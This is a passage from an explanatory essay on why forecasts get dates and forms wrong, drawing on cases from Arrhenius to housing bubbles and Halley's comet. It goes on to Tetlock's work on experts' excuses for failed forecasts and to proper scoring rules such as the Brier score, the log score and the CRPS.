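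Historians disagree about the date he gave. AIP's *The Carbon Dioxide Greenhouse Effect* (2026), an online history from the American Institute of Physics, has carbon dioxide doubling in about 3,000 years. Crawford also writes of a doubling, but in 500 years, and gives 3,000 as the figure for a world without oceans. Kitaguchi, in *The meaning of Arrhenius' paper on the greenhouse effect (1896)*, has it rising by only half in 3,000 years, from 300 to 450 parts per million, with 3.4°C of warming. The arithmetic supports Kitaguchi. If coal adds a thousandth a year and a sixth of that stays in the air, a rise of half takes

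$$\frac{0.5}{0.001 \times \tfrac{1}{6}} = 3{,}000 \text{ years}$$

and a doubling would take 6,000. Without the sea, a rise of half would take 500 years. Crawford seems to have swapped the two figures, since a sea that absorbs carbon dioxide must slow the rise.

Carbon dioxide had passed 420 parts per million by 2024, 40% more than the 300 of Arrhenius's day. At his rate this rise would have taken 2,400 years, but it took 128, so he was wrong by a factor of almost 19. He expected the sea to absorb five-sixths of emissions, leaving a sixth in the air. AIP reports that oceans and land together have absorbed about 55%, leaving 45%, which accounts for a factor of 2.7. The remaining factor of about seven comes from emissions, which since 1896 have averaged roughly seven times Högbom's figure, counting cleared forests as well as fuel. The two errors are connected because, according to AIP, the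 sea takes many thousands of years to absorb about five-sixths of the gas, and its uptake can lag when people emit the gas faster than Arrhenius expected.

He could have got much closer by assuming steady growth in coal use. A rise of half needed 3,000 years' worth of burning at the 1896 rate. If coal use grows at a rate *g*, people burn that much in

$$T = \frac{\ln(1 + 3000\,g)}{g}$$

years. Growth of 1% a year gives about 340 years, 2% gives 205 and 3% gives 150. Even with his mistake about the sea, modest growth would have turned millennia into a century or two.

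By 1908 coal use had risen noticeably, and Arrhenius partly corrected himself, writing that warming might appear within a few centuries. But others kept making the same kind of error. AIP cites a well-known estimate from 1924 that fuel burning would take 500 years to double the carbon dioxide in the air, even if the oceans absorbed none. In 1938 the English engineer Guy Callendar argued that the carbon dioxide level was already rising and warming the planet, but he too put a doubling in the distant future.

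Arrhenius also seems to have overestimated the size of the effect. Kitaguchi reports that V. Ramanathan, who reassessed the model a century later, found that it exaggerated how much heat carbon dioxide absorbs and therefore how much the planet would warm. But even a correct estimate of the warming would not have improved his date, because the date depended on how much fuel people would burn.

### Traders who ride a bubble

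People can delay an event that they themselves expect. Some economists had doubted that there was a housing bubble because they thought informed investors would sell an overpriced asset at once. *Bubbles and Crashes* (Abreu and Brunnermeier, 2003) presents a model in which informed investors instead stay invested as its price rises. Perez and Santos call it the first paper in which such investors could stop the rise by acting together but choose not to.

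In the model, a share price grows faster than the safe interest rate. At first good news justifies the growth, but at some unknown moment the true value stops keeping up. Overconfident traders keep buying, so the price continues to rise. Informed traders notice the problem one after another over several years, and none knows whether she is among the first or the last. The overconfident traders can absorb only so many sales, so the bubble bursts once a certain share of the informed traders have sold. If that never happens, it bursts when it reaches a maximum size.

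An informed trader wants to sell just before the crash. If she sells early she misses the gains, and if she sells late she loses them. She should therefore hold on as long as

$$\text{hazard of a crash} < \frac{\text{growth of the price} - \text{safe interest rate}}{\text{share of the price that a crash would wipe out}}$$

If an asset's price grows 20 percentage points a year faster than the safe rate and a crash would halve it, an investor should stay in until the hazard of a crash reaches 0.4 a year, or about a one in three chance within twelve months. When the bubble is small, a crash would cost her little, so she has good reason to wait before selling.

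We can calculate the length of the bubble from the model if we assume that the price outgrows the safe rate by 20 percentage points a year, the justified part of the boom lasts ten years on average, and the bubble bursts when half the informed traders have sold.

| | News spreads over 4 years | News spreads over 8 years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Half the informed traders know after | 2 years | 4 years |
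| The bubble bursts after | 2.3 years | 5.4 years |
| The price falls by | 36% | 66% |

When news of a bubble spreads over eight years, enough traders know about it after four years to burst it. But each trader waits almost a year and a half before selling, so the bubble lasts that much longer. A trader who has just noticed the bubble can't tell whether it will burst tomorrow or in 5.4 years. If the news spreads slowly enough, informed traders never burst the bubble.

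Abreu and Brunnermeier also show why the trigger may look trivial. Unexpected news can lead traders to sell together even if it has no bearing on what the shares are worth, because each expects the others to react to it. If too few sell, they all learn that the bubble is younger than they feared, and they buy back in. Dates known in advance don't have this effect. The news that traders consider important also changes over time. American trade figures moved share prices in the 1980s, but by the late 1990s traders ignored them and watched the chairman of the Federal Reserve. A forecaster outside the market is therefore unlikely to guess which announcement will end a boom.

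Stanley Druckenmiller, who managed George Soros's Quantum Fund, behaved much as the model describes. He knew that technology stocks were overvalued but still held internet shares in early 2000 because he thought the boom had longer to run. "We thought it was the eighth inning, and it was the ninth," he explained afterwards.

The model shows that such a delay is possible, but it doesn't show that one kept American house prices up until 2006. It takes the rising price as given and assumes that every informed trader eventually agrees the price is too high, but most housing specialists never agreed on that. Abreu and Brunnermeier expect more disagreement among professionals to make bubbles last even longer, which seems plausible, but they did not model it.

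### Pathways nobody listed

A forecaster may also overlook one of the ways the event can happen. Suppose she knows of one pathway to a collapse, with a hazard of 2% a year, and therefore expects a median wait of about 35 years. A second pathway, which nobody has thought of, has a hazard of 8% a year. Together the hazards add up to 10% a year, so the median wait is about seven years, and there is a four-in-five chance that the collapse happens through the pathway she missed.

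A forecaster who misses the pathway that produces an event can get both its date and its form wrong. The ozone forecasts made this mistake by leaving out the reactions on polar clouds. Omitting a pathway can only make the event come earlier than forecast, while omitting an obstacle, such as traders waiting for one another, makes it come later. An event that comes much earlier than a careful forecast is therefore reason to suspect that the forecaster missed a pathway, even if the known one also exists.

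### What more data can fix

More data can narrow all five errors somewhat, but in most cases part of the error remains.

| Source of error | What data can narrow | What stays open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random trigger | The chance per year | When the trigger comes |
| Growth towards a threshold | The growth rate | The threshold, if nothing similar has crossed it before |
| Wrong forecast of the driver | Its present level and trend | What people will decide to do |
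| Delay by other people | How many have noticed the problem | When they will act |
| Missing pathway | Little, unless researchers look in new places | Pathways that nobody has thought of |

The growth rate is the easiest estimate to improve, because each month adds data and shortens the distance left to the threshold. In the threshold example, after 30 months the quantity would have doubled six times at the faster rate but only a little over four times at the slower one, so the forecaster can easily tell which rate is right. The forecaster is still as uncertain about where the threshold lies as at the start.

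Publishing data on other people can change the date the data were meant to predict. In Abreu and Brunnermeier's model, the bubble lasts because traders don't know how many others have noticed it. If someone published a reliable count, traders could use it to sell together, which would change when the bubble burst. Forecasts of a driver can also change what they predict, as the ozone warnings did.

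When looking for a pathway that a model has missed, where the data come from matters more than how much there is. Scientists discovered the ozone hole through routine readings in Antarctica, not through better measurements of known reactions.

### What to expect of an honest forecast

The first four errors change when the event comes but not the direction of change. A forecaster can therefore be very confident about direction, make no mistakes, and still have to give a wide range of dates. Suppose a forecaster is certain that a collapse will happen, but it needs a quantity to cross a threshold and then needs a trigger. If the six crossing times in the table of doublings are equally likely, and the trigger has a 20% chance of occurring each year after the crossing, there is a 10% chance that the collapse comes within about five years and a 10% chance that it takes more than 15 and a half,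 with a median of a little over eight.

Even a range this wide rules things out. The forecast gave less than a 4% chance that nothing would happen within 20 years, so if nothing has happened by then, the forecaster should doubt her assumptions. Someone who gives a narrow range is claiming that all five errors are small. That can be reasonable for a well-studied process that has a measured threshold and needs no trigger, but it wasn't for Bloomberg's forecast that a recession was certain within twelve months.

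A forecaster should be less confident about the form than about the direction, because a forecast of the form includes the direction. "House prices will fall and set off a run on the banks" can't be more likely than "house prices will fall". If she gives the fall a 90% chance, and a 60% chance of setting off a bank run if it happens, the full forecast has a 54% chance. She should also keep some probability for forms she hasn't thought of. No formula gives the right amount, but it should be larger when the process is new or when nobody has observed it under similar conditions.

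### When something offsets the mechanism

A real mechanism can also fail to produce the forecast change because something else outweighs it. Suppose a push in one direction starts at one unit and doubles every ten years, against an opposing push of eight units. If the opposing push stays at eight, the first overtakes it after 30 years, and the forecast looks wrong until then. If the opposing push also doubles every ten years, it stays eight times as strong, and change continues in the opposite direction from the forecast even though the forecaster was right about the mechanism.

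Pollution temporarily offset global warming in this way. According to AIP, the rise in temperature paused in the twentieth century as smog and other pollution increased, until the steady buildup of carbon dioxide overtook the effect. Smog particles drop out of the air within weeks, whereas much of the carbon dioxide stays for centuries, so pollution would have had to keep growing to hold the warming back.

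Many of Arrhenius's critics thought that the oceans or faster-growing plants would always absorb any surplus carbon dioxide. As late as 1948, a respected expert wrote that the carbon cycle could cope with the carbon from fossil fuels. Högbom himself had estimated that the carbon dioxide from coal roughly balanced what the weathering of rocks removed. Arrhenius's calculation of how the gas traps heat couldn't prove them wrong, because it didn't show whether the gas would accumulate. Charles Keeling settled the question by the early 1960s, when his measurements showed that carbon dioxide in the air was rising fast.

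The forecast direction is less likely to be right than the mechanism is to be real, because something may permanently offset the mechanism. A forecaster who is 95% sure of the mechanism, and 90% sure that nothing will permanently offset it, should give the direction a probability of about 86%. For years, a permanent offset can look just like a long delay, so it helps to measure whether the opposing process is keeping up with the mechanism.

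## When a later event vindicates the mechanism

Suppose a forecaster warns that American companies have taken on too much short-term debt and will cause a recession within five years by cutting jobs to meet their payments. A recession begins in the fourth year. The forecaster will probably claim to have been right about the debt, but recessions have many causes, and this one might have happened anyway. We can use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief based on evidence, to work out how much credit the forecaster deserves.

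### How far belief should move

In its odds form the rule is

$$\frac{P(M \mid E)}{P(\text{not } M \mid E)} = \frac{P(M)}{P(\text{not } M)} \times \frac{P(E \mid M)}{P(E \mid \text{not } M)}$$

Here *M* is the claim that the mechanism is at work, *E* is the event, and the bar means "given". An observer multiplies their starting odds on the mechanism by the last fraction, the likelihood ratio. This is the probability of the event if the mechanism is at work, divided by that probability if it isn't.

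Say the observer initially gives the debt mechanism a 30% chance, or odds of 3 to 7. If it is at work, a recession within five years has a probability of 90%. If it isn't, the probability is still 54%, the long-run chance that a recession starts in any five-year period. The recession therefore changes the odds to

$$\frac{3}{7} \times \frac{0.90}{0.54} = \frac{5}{7}$$

which is a probability of about 42%. The forecaster named a cause and a deadline and the event came in time, yet the observer should still think that the mechanism was probably not at work. A bolder theory would hardly have helped. If it had made the recession certain, belief would have risen to 44%.

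A correct forecast supports a theory more when its deadline is tighter. The long-run chance of a recession starting in any one year is only 14%, so if the theory had implied a 60% chance for the coming year and the recession had come, belief in the theory would have risen to 65%.

Evidence about the cause can do better still. Suppose researchers compare similar companies and find that those with loans to renew cut far more jobs than the rest. If this finding has a probability of 80% when the mechanism is at work and 2% when it isn't, the odds become

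$$\frac{5}{7} \times \frac{0.80}{0.02} \approx 28.6$$

and belief jumps to about 97%. The recession is what everyone will remember, but it moved belief by 12 points and the comparison of payrolls moved it by 55.

Multiplying the two ratios assumes that, once the observer knows whether the mechanism is at work, learning that a recession happened does not change the chance of the payroll finding. That could easily be false, because banks may refuse to renew loans in any recession. The finding might then have a 20% chance even if debt did not start the recession, and belief in the mechanism would rise only to 74%.

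### Tests of vindication

These results depended largely on the probabilities of 54% and 2%, and we find tests of vindication by asking what keeps such probabilities low. The simplest test is whether the event was unlikely without the mechanism, which we can often judge from a base rate. If an event had a 54% chance of happening anyway, its occurrence can multiply the odds in favor of the mechanism by at most 1.85, however good the forecaster's reasons were.

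It also matters whether anyone has traced the path from the stated cause to the event. The most useful links to check are those that would look different if something else had caused it. The payroll comparison is one such link, but the companies' large debts are not, because the companies would have had them whatever the cause.

Rival causes need attention because the 2% chance of seeing the payroll finding if the mechanism isn't at work is an average across all of them. Suppose one rival accounts for a tenth of the credence not given to the mechanism and would produce the finding 80% of the time. The average is then at least 8%, and belief in the mechanism can rise to at most 88%, so an observer who hasn't thought of that rival will be too confident.

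The last test is whether the forecaster fixed the claim beforehand. An analyst who tries 30 patterns after the event, each with a 2% chance of fitting by luck, has a 45% chance of finding at least one that fits. Someone who gives a vague warning and decides later what it meant has the same advantage.

A predicted event can happen later for a different reason. After the Federal Reserve cut interest rates to zero in 2008, conservative economists and commentators published an open letter warning of soaring inflation. It didn't come, and when Bloomberg contacted the signatories, none acknowledged an error, according to Macmillan Learning. Inflation did soar in 2021 and 2022, about ten years after the letter. By then a pandemic had disrupted supply, governments had sent households large sums of money, and a war had raised energy prices. The Fed had also bought trillions of dollars of bonds during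 the pandemic, which may well have contributed. But those purchases were a new and larger round of easing, so their effects can't show that the earlier policy was going to cause high inflation.

| Event and mechanism | Unlikely otherwise? | Path traced? | Rivals excluded? | Fixed beforehand? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fall in US house prices, from a bubble | Yes, on the record since the 1930s | Mostly | Only in part | Yes, but without a date |
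| Ozone hole, from chlorine | Yes | Yes | Yes | The chlorine in 1974, the clouds in 1986 |
| Recession of 2020, from tight money | Fairly, at about 20% within 17 months | No | No, a virus is enough | Yes |
| Inflation of 2021–22, from the Fed's earlier policy | Not over ten years | No | No | Only loosely |

The ozone case is the strongest vindication because the measurements of 1987 would have been so improbable if chlorine were not responsible. In the housing case, the fall in prices is strong evidence against the view that fundamentals justified the prices of 2005. But a large fall was likely under both Baker's account and the later one by Chodorow-Reich and colleagues, in which a real improvement in fundamentals starts the boom and buyers overreact, so the fall doesn't help us choose between them. The rebound after 2012 fits the later account better.

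The table has no row for the recession calls of 2011 and 2022 because there was no later event to test, though the forecasters could still say that the recession was late.

### "I was only off on timing"

In the debt example, five years without a recession should lower belief in the mechanism from 30% to about 9%, because that outcome had a 10% chance if the mechanism was at work and a 46% chance if it wasn't. Now suppose a recession starts in year seven, and the forecaster says that only the timing was off. The original forecast left a 10% chance of no recession by the deadline, which included perhaps a 6% chance of one starting in years six to ten. Without the mechanism, the chance that the next recession would start in those years was about 25%. The late recession was about four times as likely without the mechanism as with it, so belief should stay at about 9%.

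The same recession in year seven would support the mechanism much more strongly if the forecaster had allowed for delay. If the original forecast had put 50% on the first five years and 40% on the next five, the recession would raise belief in the mechanism to 41%. A late event can support a mechanism only to the extent that the forecaster said beforehand that it might be late.

Experts rarely judge their own misses this way. In one of two studies reported in a 1998 paper, Tetlock asked professional observers of world politics how close past events had come to turning out differently. The experts tended to reject close calls that threatened their preferred theory of history, in effect denying that they had almost been wrong. Someone who trusts nuclear deterrence, for example, has a reason to deny that the Cuban missile crisis almost ended in war.

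In the other study, the experts had made conditional forecasts, and Tetlock questioned them once the outcomes were clear. Those whose forecasts had failed now readily accepted close calls as evidence that they had been almost right. Both tendencies were strongest among experts who scored high on a measure of preferring simple, settled explanations. Each answer could be reasonable alone, since some crises really do come closer than others to ending differently. The pattern is suspicious because the experts accepted that history could easily have gone differently when this protected their forecasts, but denied it when denying it protected their theories.

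Tetlock spent almost 20 years collecting forecasts for *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). The typical expert had a doctorate and 12 years' experience. Experts gave probabilities for three possible outcomes, such as slow, moderate or fast economic growth. Tetlock sorted them by how they thought, using labels from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. "Hedgehogs" apply one big idea to everything, while "foxes" combine many smaller ideas and doubt grand theories.

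LeCompte's review of *Expert Political Judgment* lists seven defences that experts used after failed forecasts. Some experts said that the test was flawed or that nobody can predict such things. Others blamed an improbable outside shock or bad luck. The rest asked for partial credit because the event had nearly happened, because it would still happen, or because their mistake was the right one to make given what was at stake. Hedgehogs used these defences to excuse serious errors more than foxes did.

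Tetlock compared how far experts changed their minds with how far Bayes' rule required them to. He calculated the required change from their answers, given beforehand, about how likely an outcome was if their own view was right and if a rival view was right. After a wrong forecast, foxes moved 59% of the required distance and hedgehogs only 19%. After a correct one, foxes moved 60% and hedgehogs 80%.

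Applying those percentages to the debt example shows how much this matters. Everyone starts with 30% belief in the mechanism.

| | Bayes' rule | Fox | Hedgehog |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recession within five years | 42% | 37% | 39% |
| No recession within five years | 9% | 17% | 26% |

The overall chance of a recession in the example is 65%. If we weight the two outcomes by their probabilities, the fox's belief stays at 30% on average, as Bayes' rule requires, while the hedgehog's averages about 35%. A hedgehog can therefore expect to become more confident over a run of forecasts without learning anything that justifies it.

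Tetlock also adjusted the scores to account for the excuses. Awarding partial credit for near misses helped the hedgehogs, who had more misses to excuse, but LeCompte reports that only implausibly large adjustments closed the gap in accuracy. Collins notes in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that many experts claimed near misses for themselves, but almost nobody suggested that a rival's failed forecast shouldn't count.

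### Objections to Tetlock's scoring

The economist Bryan Caplan argues in *My Defense of Experts Against the Leading Expert* (Bet On It) that Tetlock's questions were "too hard for experts, and too easy for chimps". Tetlock's "chimp" is a guesser who gives every outcome the same probability. Tetlock avoided questions with obvious answers, on which experts would have done well. He also divided the possible answers into sensible ranges, so the chimp could not predict anything absurd. This is a fair criticism of the book's best-known finding, that experts barely beat random guessing, but it has little bearing on how experts reacted to their own mistakes.

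John Cochrane, another economist, raised an objection that matters more for mechanism-based forecasts. His *In Defense of the Hedgehogs* (Cato Unbound, 2011) distinguishes forecasts of what will happen from forecasts of what would happen if a government adopted some policy. Past correlations are enough for the first kind. The slope of the yield curve helps predict recessions, but a government could not prevent a recession by changing the slope. Knowledge of causes is mainly useful for the second kind, and Cochrane thought Tetlock had asked for the first. On this view, an expert could understand a mechanism well and still score badly.

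Dan Gardner and Tetlock replied in Cato Unbound's *An Unpredicted Outcome of Our Exchange* (2011) that conditional forecasts are very hard to score. Governments rarely adopt a policy exactly as the forecaster meant it, so after a miss the forecaster can always say that the condition didn't hold. Gardner and Tetlock agreed that Cochrane's idea deserved a test but doubted it would succeed, partly because experts tend to judge probabilities worse as they combine more events. Cochrane has a point that an unmet condition excuses a forecast, which is why forecasters should state their conditions precisely, but this doesn't excuse someone who comes up with a condition after missing a date.

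Some hedgehogs complained that the study's deadlines were too short. They thought irreversible trends were under way and the long-run shape of the world was clear, even if particular events were hard to date. As Collins reports, Tetlock answered that hedgehogs disagreed so much about these trends that only a few could be right. This counts against hedgehogs as a group but doesn't refute any one of them. According to LeCompte's review, hedgehog experts did especially badly on long-term forecasts, which is more damaging to their complaint. Even so, Tetlock's evidence covers years rather than generations. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) write that his later forecasting tournaments, which aimed to help intelligence analysts, needed questions that resolved quickly.

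One weakness of the figures on updating is that they depend on probabilities experts gave in a survey, and Collins suspects that many of those were off the top of the head. An expert who later decides the numbers were careless has an honest reason to update less than they require. But that reason applies equally after a success, when hedgehogs made most of the required update.

### When the plea is correct

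Edmond Halley used Newton's theory to calculate that a comet last seen in 1682 would return in 1758. By that November nobody had reported seeing it. The French mathematician Alexis Clairaut then announced that the pull of Jupiter and Saturn had made this orbit about 600 days longer than the previous one, and that the comet would pass closest to the sun within a month of mid-April 1759. An amateur astronomer spotted it on Christmas Day 1758, and it passed the sun on 13 March. Clairaut's announcement implied that Halley was wrong only about the timing, and the comet's return confirmed this.

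The philosopher Imre Lakatos used the comet as one of his main examples of good science, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) says it returned exactly when Halley predicted. In fact it came late, which makes it an even better illustration of Lakatos's theory. He thought that scientists work with a "hard core" of central claims and a set of auxiliary hypotheses that connect those claims to observations. Astronomers can't predict what they will see in the night sky from Newton's laws alone, because they also need the positions, masses and speeds of the planets. When a prediction fails, it follows only that something in the whole set is wrong, so scientists may keep the core and change an auxiliary hypothesis.

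Many mechanism-based forecasts have the same structure, with the cause as the core and the date usually derived from further assumptions about speeds, thresholds and other people's behaviour. So it isn't irrational to keep believing in a mechanism after a missed date. Lakatos judges the revisions that follow. He calls a series of theories "progressive" if each new version predicts something that neither its predecessor nor its rivals would lead anyone to expect, and some of these predictions come true. It is "degenerating" if the revisions predict nothing new or their new predictions keep failing. Clairaut's revision gave a date and a margin of error before the comet appeared. Lakatos's standard example of degeneration was Marxism, which predicted that the first socialist revolution would happen in the most industrialised society. When it happened in Russia, Marxists explained why, but Lakatos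 complained that such explanations were "all cooked up after the event".

The revisions in the earlier cases differ in the same way. The cloud reactions that Solomon and colleagues added to ozone chemistry implied much more chlorine monoxide than the old theory allowed, and the expeditions found it. The debt service ratio that Chinn and Ferrara added to the yield curve also makes a new prediction, but nobody can test it until the curve inverts again. ECRI's "window of vulnerability" mostly protected its 2011 call, because it explained why no recession had come but gave no date or sign for recognising the next one.

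Lakatos's distinction can't be used to predict who will turn out to be right. Mercury's orbit did not quite match Newton's theory, and the natural repair was to look for an unseen body pulling on the planet. Astronomers never found one, and Einstein's theory eventually explained the mismatch. Lakatos still thought they had been right to stay with Newton in the meantime. Copernicus's followers, by contrast, were eventually vindicated. If the earth moves around the sun, the nearest stars should appear to shift slightly during the year, but the shift was too small for astronomers to detect until 1838, almost three centuries after Copernicus published.

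Lakatos also allowed that a degenerating programme might recover, and he set no time limit. Paul Feyerabend objected that if scientists may wait for a recovery, they have no rule for when to stop. Someone judging a forecast needs such a rule, even if a scientist may be able to work without one.

### Earning credit for a late event

A forecaster can supply that rule by stating a deadline and a failure condition with the original forecast. Both should be clear enough to pass what Gardner and Tetlock call the clairvoyance test: someone who could see the future could tell whether the forecast came true without asking what it meant. Such a test is of little use unless the forecaster accepts its result. Achuthan set one for ECRI's 2011 recession call but then moved the date.

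After a missed deadline, a forecaster's claim to have been right but early deserves some credit if the stated cause is still measurably present, as the gap between house prices and rents was in 2006. The forecaster should also be able to name the cause of the delay and point to evidence of it other than the delay itself. Clairaut could do this because astronomers already knew where Jupiter and Saturn were. The forecaster should then use the explanation to make a new forecast with its own deadline, and should be willing to accept the same claim from a rival with equally good evidence. Tetlock's experts were almost never willing to do so.

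Each extension should still count against the forecast. If the forecaster in the debt example restarts the forecast period with the same confidence and misses again, belief should fall from 9% to 2%.

The failure condition can be an event instead of a date. In 2002 Baker could have written that he was wrong about the bubble if rents caught up while house prices held steady, whenever that happened. He could have added that he would give up the explanation if most of the gap between prices and rents remained after ten years. This would have let him be years early without letting him wait forever. He would have passed, because most of the gap had closed by early 2012.

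## How to score forecasts of timing and form

A deadline and a failure condition show whether a forecast failed, but not how badly. If an event doesn't happen, a forecaster who called it certain made a bigger mistake than one who gave it a 60% chance. Statisticians measure such differences with scoring rules, formulas that turn a forecast and an outcome into a number. Forecasters can game some of these formulas, and others give a near miss a worse score than no warning at all.

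### Proper scoring rules

If forecasters are scored by the probability they gave to whatever happened, they can do better by exaggerating. Metaculus, a website where members of the public make forecasts, shows this with a fair die in its *Scores FAQ*. The chance of rolling a six is about 17%, but a forecaster who says 17% averages 0.72 points, while one who says 5% averages 0.80.

A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster gets her best expected score by stating what she really believes, and strictly proper if anything else gives her a worse one. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call this property essential. The two most common strictly proper rules for yes-or-no questions, as *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) sets them out, are

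$$\text{Brier score} = (p - y)^2$$

$$\text{logarithmic score} = -\ln(\text{probability given to what happened})$$

where *p* is the forecast probability and *y* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Both are penalties, so lower is better.

A little algebra shows why the Brier score is proper. If a forecaster believes the probability is *q* but states *p*, she expects a penalty of

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = q(1-q) + (p-q)^2$$

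She can't change *q*(1 − *q*), which reflects her uncertainty about the event. The other term disappears only if she states *p* = *q*.

The two rules differ most when a forecaster is nearly certain and wrong. If she gives 99% to something that doesn't happen, the Brier score is 0.98 and the log score is 4.6. At 99.9% the Brier score barely changes, but the log score rises to 6.9, and at 100% it is infinite. Goldman Sachs's June 2022 forecast of a 30% chance of a recession within a year has a Brier score of 0.09 and a log score of 0.36. Bloomberg's 100% forecast from that October has a Brier score of 1 and an infinite log score.

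This comparison isn't quite fair, since the two forecasts cover different twelve-month periods. Gneiting and Raftery write that scores are directly comparable only for exactly the same set of situations, because some things are harder to predict than others. Forecasters often try to allow for difficulty by dividing their score by that of a simple reference forecast, such as the base rate. The resulting "skill score" is generally not proper, although for the Brier score the gain from dishonesty becomes negligible over many forecasts. Subtracting the reference's score is safer, because the forecaster can't change the amount subtracted.

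### The double penalty

Suppose a forecaster predicts an event for year 5, and it happens in year 6. If judges ask one yes-or-no question for each year, she is wrong about both years, while someone who said "never" is wrong only about year 6. Their total Brier scores are 2 and 1, so the forecaster who missed by a year does twice as badly as the one who said it would never happen.

A forecast that gets an event's time or place wrong can be penalized twice, once for missing the event and once for predicting it when or where it didn't happen. Weather forecasters call this the double penalty. *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting* describes it for a storm that a model puts in the wrong place, and *Review of Low Voltage Load Forecasting* (2021) describes it for a peak in household electricity use that a model predicts half an hour too early. In both cases, a forecast with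 no storm or peak can get a better score.

The solar wind is a stream of particles from the sun. Over about four weeks in late 2006, its measured speed near the earth rose sharply three times. *Time-Window Approaches to Space-Weather Forecast Metrics* (Owens, 2018) compares a forecast that had all three surges, each about one or two days off, with a flat line at the period's average speed.

| | Forecast with three surges | Flat line |
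| --- | --- | --- |
| Typical error (root mean square) | 114 km/s | 99 km/s |
| Hours wrongly forecast as fast | 109 | 0 |
| Fast hours missed | 124 | 192 |
| Total wrong hours, out of 655 | 233 | 192 |

The flat line scores better on both measures, though it would be useless to anyone who wanted to know whether a surge was coming. Owens had adjusted the forecast afterwards to fit the measurements better, so the example illustrates the scoring problem but isn't a fair test of the model.

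The double penalty also affects what people and models learn to predict. *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting* (2025) considers a quantity that varies around zero with a standard deviation of 1, and a forecast of it with standard deviation *σ* and correlation *ρ* with the truth. The mean squared error is then

$$1 + \sigma^2 - 2\rho\sigma$$

which is lowest when *σ* = *ρ*. At a correlation of 0.5, a forecast that varies as much as the real quantity has an error of 1, no better than a forecast of zero every time. Halving its swings reduces the error to 0.75. A model trained on this measure therefore learns to make its storms too weak.

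Yearly Brier scores are still proper, and someone who admits she is unsure of the date can largely avoid the double penalty. If the forecaster had put 20% on each of the years from 4 to 8, her penalty would have been 0.64 for year 6 plus 0.16 for the other four years combined. The total of 0.80 is lower than the penalty for forecasting "never". But yearly scores ignore how far off the date was, so naming year 5 gets the same penalty as naming year 19.

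Owens recommends adding measures that allow for some error in timing. Judges can define a surge in advance and match each forecast surge to a real one, or they can compare forecast and outcome over longer and longer windows to find the scale at which the forecast becomes useful, which may be a week rather than an hour. They have to write the windows into the rules beforehand, because widening one after the event would excuse a miss as a timing error.

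### Scoring a whole distribution of dates

A different question removes most of the problem. If judges ask each year whether the event has happened *yet*, the forecaster who named year 5 is wrong for one year, while the one who said "never" is wrong from year 6 onwards. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) applies this idea to every moment:

$$\text{CRPS} = \int \left(\mathbb{1}\{s \ge t\} - F(s)\right)^2 ds$$

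Here *t* is the time of the event, and *F*(*s*) is the forecaster's probability that it happens by time *s*. The symbol 𝟙 is 0 before the event and 1 afterwards. The bracket is the difference between the forecast and what happened at time *s*, so its square is a Brier score. The integral adds up these scores over time. The result is in years, and for a forecaster who names a single date, it is the number of years by which she missed.

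Take three forecasters and an event that comes exactly six years after they publish. A is sure that it will come within four years and spreads her belief evenly over them. B spreads his evenly over twelve years. C doubts that it will happen soon, if at all. She spreads 30% evenly over twenty years and gives 70% to later or never. Over twenty years their scores are

$$A = \int_0^4 \left(\tfrac{s}{4}\right)^2 ds + \int_4^6 1^2\, ds = 1.33 + 2 = 3.33$$

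$$B = \int_0^6 \left(\tfrac{s}{12}\right)^2 ds + \int_6^{12} \left(1-\tfrac{s}{12}\right)^2 ds = 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.00$$

$$C = \int_0^6 (0.015s)^2\, ds + \int_6^{20} (1-0.015s)^2\, ds = 0.02 + 9.12 = 9.14$$

Most of A's penalty comes from years 4 to 6, when she was certain the event had already happened. C's penalty comes almost entirely from the fourteen years after the event, because she gave it so little chance of having happened by then.

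| | CRPS at year 5, before the event | CRPS over 20 years, event at year 6 | CRPS over 20 years if the event never comes | Log score, event at year 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 2.33 | 3.33 | 17.33 | Infinite |
| B | 0.29 | 1.00 | 12.00 | 2.48 |
| C | 0.01 | 9.14 | 0.60 | 4.20 |

At year 5, C ranks first, with an almost perfect score, and A ranks last. Over twenty years, B ranks first and C last. C stays ahead of B until about ten months after the event, and ahead of A until after year 10, because a forecaster who expected nothing is penalized only for the time after the event. If the judges stopped scoring on the day of the event, a forecast of "never" would always get a perfect score of zero.

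The log score for a date uses the probability density, or probability per year, that the forecaster assigned to the moment of the event. At year 6, B's density was 1/12 per year and C's was 0.015. A's was zero, so her penalty is infinite and she drops below C. This fits a wider pattern that *Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting* (2025) reports in forecasts of Covid-19 and forecasts from M5, a large competition. Forecasters with wide distributions generally ranked at least as high on the log score as on the CRPS, and those with narrow distributions at least as high on the CRPS as on the log score.

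A could have avoided the infinite penalty by spreading 95% of her probability over the first four years and the remaining 5% over the next sixteen. Her log score would then have been 5.8, still worse than C's, and her CRPS would have improved only from 3.33 to 3.03. Metaculus adds a thin uniform layer to every distribution to prevent infinite penalties. For judging dates, the CRPS seems the better main measure because it gives credit for being close. The log score is a useful check on forecasters who rule out possible dates.

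Both scores are proper, but the table covers only one event. B's lead doesn't show that his beliefs were the most reasonable in year 0, any more than a lottery win shows that buying the ticket was wise. Judges need many forecasts from each person before they can infer much about skill from the averages.

### Events that have not happened yet

At year 5, the judges in the example know only that the event will come after year 5, if at all. Statisticians call this right-censoring. Long-range forecasts are in this state for most of the time they cover, so it matters whether judges can grade them fairly before the event.

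Taggart, Loveday and Louis (2026), in *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring*, work out which scores remain valid. All three are at the Australian Bureau of Meteorology, where a flood model may look only seven days ahead and the river may not flood in that time. For full distributions the answer is simple. Judges stop the integral at the evaluation date, *τ*:

$$\text{CRPS}_\tau = \int_0^\tau \left(\mathbb{1}\{s \ge t\} - F(s)\right)^2 ds$$

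This is a threshold-weighted score, with full weight up to *τ* and none after it. All the scores in the example are of this kind, with *τ* at 5 or 20 years. The log score has a similar version. If the event comes before *τ*, the forecaster gets the usual log score for its date. Otherwise, she gets the log score for the probability she gave to its not coming by *τ*. At year 5, this version gives B 0.54, C 0.08 and A infinity, because A had ruled out what happened.

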